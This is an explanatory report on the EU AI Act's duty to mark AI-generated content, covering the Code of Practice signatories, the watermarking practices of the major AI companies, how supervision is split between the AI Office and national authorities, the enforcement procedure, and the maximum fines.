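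The signatories of the marking section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as two European companies known for synthetic media, the image model developer Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. The list doesn't include Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, or the image generator companies Midjourney and Stability AI. Adobe, Amazon and Apple are also absent, although Adobe belongs to the group behind the C2PA metadata standard.

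The figure of 103 overstates how many companies have promised to mark their own output, because model developers and companies that sell marking or detection tools can sign the marking section without having a duty under Article 50(2). Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council also signed the marking section, presumably because they provide their own AI systems.

### What the companies mark

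Marking was patchy before the law required it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) noted that techniques for marking images were well developed, but it was unclear how widely companies used them. The newsletter writer mvidmar (2026) cites an analysis of 50 of the most widely used AI systems, which found that only 38% had adequate watermarking.

Text watermarking was further behind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that in November 2025 Google watermarked its text but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. OpenAI had a text watermark but had not released it, partly because it feared the effect on non-native English speakers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since introduced text watermarks.

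OpenAI started adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio on 31 July, two days before the marking duty began. An OpenAI help page written between then and October lists both kinds of mark for images but only the watermark for audio. The Code normally requires signed metadata for audio too, so OpenAI's audio marking still seems to have been incomplete under the Code when the page was written. OpenAI also warns on the page that coverage varies by product, model, file type and export method.

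OpenAI announced its plans for watermarking text on 5 October. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), it calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and describes a phased introduction. The next day, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry the watermark in the EU "within weeks". If OpenAI kept to that schedule, it met the December deadline.

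The detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when OpenAI aims for a 1% false-positive rate. Nemecek and colleagues measured 39% for the open-source version of Google's watermark, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different models and texts. According to Rijo's article, detection falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models through its API could opt in to the text watermark from October. A start-up that sells a writing app built this way has to turn on the watermark or mark the text by other means, because the duty to mark text normally falls on the app's provider.

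Google uses SynthID in images, video, audio and text. Anthropic watermarks text and adds C2PA metadata to generated files where the format allows it. Microsoft has put C2PA metadata into its Designer and Paint programs, and Meta developed the watermarks Stable Signature and AudioSeal, according to mvidmar. This doesn't show that every Microsoft or Meta product was ready by 2 December, since a company can develop a watermark without using it in all its products. Microsoft, Meta and Mistral have committed to adding both watermarks and metadata by signing the Code.

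xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have made no such commitment, but the legal duty is the same for any chatbot or image generator they offer in the EU, though not for model weights they merely publish.

### What signing achieves

The Commission and the AI Board judged the Code adequate in July 2026, so signatories can rely on its measures to show that they meet the marking and labelling duties. Companies can't choose individual commitments, but they can sign one section without the other. A senior executive has to sign the form, and a company can later withdraw by letter.

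The main benefit of signing the Code is simpler supervision. According to the Guidelines, authorities will focus on whether a signatory has done what the Code requires. They may also reduce a company's fine because it carried out its commitments. The European Commission describes signing as a "legally certain" way to show compliance.

That description is generous, because the Code gives no presumption of conformity, according to recital 41. Following the Code is therefore only evidence of compliance, whereas a presumption would require an authority to show that a signatory's marks fell short. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that signing is not "a safe harbour" and that national authorities can still investigate how signatories mark their output.

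The amending law also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the Code general validity across the EU. The legislators considered this power unnecessary for codes with so little legal effect.

A careful signatory's protection depends partly on who supervises it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so to fault the signatory it would have to explain why measures the Commission had called adequate were not enough. A national authority or a court could disagree more easily. A company that signs but does little gets almost no protection, because both benefits depend on carrying out the measures.

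### What non-signatories have to show

The European Commission says in *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that companies that do not sign the Code should be able to explain and document how their measures meet the legal requirements, if necessary through a gap analysis against the Code.

Suppose a company that hasn't signed the Code has an image generator that adds a watermark but no signed metadata. The Code would normally require both. The company could try to justify the missing metadata by showing that its watermark survives cropping, compression and screenshots well enough to meet the four legal criteria on its own. It would need test results, including error rates, and a detector that outsiders can use. A signatory must prove nearly the same things to replace the two layers with another technique, so not signing saves the company little of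 this work.

Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their systems, because authorities will know less about how they comply. The European Commission says different national authorities will assess non-signatories' measures individually. A small company selling an app in several countries might therefore have to defend the same watermark more than once, and the authorities could reach different conclusions. This is much less of a problem for xAI because Grok has a single supervisor.

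### Who enforces the duty

The AI Office supervises AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on, such as ChatGPT. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. Grok falls into both groups because xAI developed the model and X is a very large online platform.

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, are responsible for most other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The table shows how the rules in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 apply to some examples.

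| Case | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's marking of text and images | AI Office |
| A chatbot built into a very large social network, using another company's model | AI Office |
| A start-up's illustration app, using another company's model | National authority |
| An advertising agency's labelling of deepfakes made with ChatGPT | National authority |
| A bank's customer chatbot, using another company's model | National authority |
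| A text generator that an EU institution develops for its own staff | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Even where a company uses its own model, national authorities keep responsibility for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and for certain systems used in critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the courts. These exceptions don't apply to systems that are part of a very large platform.

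The division gives most of the best-known generators a single supervisor, which should prevent 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about ChatGPT. But a picture from ChatGPT and one from a small app that uses OpenAI's image model can come under different authorities, even if both pictures contain the same watermark.

The AI Office also has to work alongside the Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA). For a system built into a very large platform, the platform's risk assessments and audits under the DSA are the starting point. Information from a case under one law can serve as evidence under the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission would need the company's consent to use what it learns in its DSA investigation of X in an AI Act case about Grok.

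### Are the authorities ready?

National authorities should have been in place by August 2025, but in July 2026 the legislators still cited the authorities' "delayed establishment" as a reason to postpone the rules for high-risk AI. That postponement gave the authorities little or no extra time for Article 50, whose labelling duty they have had to enforce since 2 August 2026.

Even a fully staffed national authority needs people who can test whether a watermark survives compression or whether a detector's error rate is credible. Smaller countries may have difficulty finding them. The AI Office is responsible for the largest providers, which reduces the burden, but national authorities could still have to supervise thousands of small apps.

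Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 makes the AI Office responsible for more systems and requires that it receive "adequate resources", but doesn't specify a budget or number of staff. Its funding still depends on the EU's normal budget procedure. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and, if national authorities agree, borrow their investigators. If it finds a breach, it can also make the company pay the full cost of the investigation.

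### From a complaint to a decision

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion launches an image generator built on the company's own general-purpose model in September 2026. A journalist runs 50 of the generator's pictures through the company's public detector, which finds no mark in any of them.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a journalist can do so without being a customer or a victim. A complaint about plain text would be harder to support, because companies can restrict their text detectors to approved experts.

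A national authority that receives the complaint can't take over the case, because the AI Office is responsible for this system. But the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into the matter. The AI Office then has up to four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. This deadline applies only to requests from authorities, so a journalist who writes directly to the AI Office has no similar guarantee of an answer.

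The AI Office can ask the company for information even before it opens an investigation. It can send a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or adopt a formal decision, which makes an answer compulsory. In either case, false or misleading answers can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. For this company the maximum is €20 million.

The AI Office can open an investigation if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it must tell the company when it does. It can order the company to keep relevant documents and give access to the generator. Access is probably the most useful power in a marking case, since experts can then produce their own pictures, alter them and check whether the marks survive. Officials can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They need a judge's permission if national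 law requires it. The AI Office can also inspect remotely, including when a company has no office in the EU to visit.

The company may offer to settle, for example by adding a watermark within two months and letting an independent laboratory test it. If the AI Office is satisfied, it can make these commitments binding and close the case without finding a breach. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave incorrect information, or if the facts change significantly.

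If there is no settlement, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering before it can decide that there was a breach. The company can respond and, subject to confidentiality, see the evidence in the file.

The final decision can fine the company and order it to fix its marking by a certain date. If the company misses that date, the AI Office can add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, or about €5.5 million a day, the daily penalty could reach roughly €274,000. A delay of 100 days could cost it more than €27 million on top of the fine.

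The AI Office can also restrict the generator or withdraw it from the market after notifying the national authorities concerned. The company can challenge the fine and any daily penalties at the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase them.

This procedure gives the company many safeguards and sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a determined company could probably keep a case going for a long time while its unmarked pictures continued to spread. The commitments procedure may therefore do more for the public than a large fine imposed several years later.

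National authorities handle cases against smaller apps, using their powers under the AI Act and the EU's general law on product checks. Each member state sets its own detailed rules on penalties, which can include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

### How large the fines can be

For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking the marking duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, the lower amount applies. Jarovsky notes that the ban on nudifiers has a higher maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

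A firm with an annual turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for failing to mark its output, since 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million could pay no more than €600,000, because the lower figure applies to small firms. If the higher figure applied, its maximum fine would be €15 million, or three-quarters of its turnover.

The 2026 amendments extended this relief to small mid-caps, companies that have recently outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. But the extension covers only the lower categories of fine, so small mid-caps get no relief if they break the ban on nudifiers.

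| Company | Worldwide turnover | Maximum for marking | Maximum for nudifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | €20 million | €600,000 | €1.4 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €35 million |
| Larger company | €200 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €140 million |
| Technology giant | €100 billion | €3 billion | €7 billion |

The difference is greatest for the small mid-cap, whose maximum fine for a nudifier is almost 12 times its maximum for missing marks. For the large company and the technology giant, the ratio is always seven to three. For both violations, the percentages exceed the fixed amounts once turnover passes €500 million.

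Fines may be far below these limits. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how well the company cooperated. A start-up whose watermark failed after a software update would probably be treated differently from a company that switched off its marks to save money.

The maximum fine may also be too low to worry some small operators. An anonymous website that earns €500,000 a year from generating fake product reviews could be fined at most €15,000 for leaving them unmarked, and an authority would first have to find its owner. Removing the service from the market would probably be a greater threat than the fine.

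People who only use AI tools can't be fined for a missing watermark. *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* ("The new EU regulation has taken effect, the tricks with AI are over"; Gábor, 2026), published by the Hungarian news site Index on the day of the December deadline, asked whether students and businesses that use AI should be afraid. Students can't be fined under Article 50 for their homework, although their schools may have their own rules. However, a business that fails to label its deepfakes faces the same maximum fine as a provider whose output lacks the required marks.

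### The first four months

The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that the enforcement powers of the Commission and the national authorities began on 2 August 2026. Until 2 December, however, they could enforce the marking duty only against new systems because of the transition period.

Even a prompt complaint about a new system could easily have been unresolved in December. If a national authority had sent the AI Office a request on 2 August, the Office would have had until 2 December to say whether it would act. A final decision would still have required evidence, preliminary findings and time for the company to respond.

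The public may not hear about the first cases for some time, because the AI Office doesn't have to announce that it has requested information or opened an investigation. It does have to publish decisions that make commitments binding or find a breach, including the company's name and any penalty.

The five-year limit on AI Office action starts only when a continuing breach ends, so a company can't avoid a penalty by letting the breach continue. If a generator's output remains unmarked until 2030, the AI Office has until 2035 to act.
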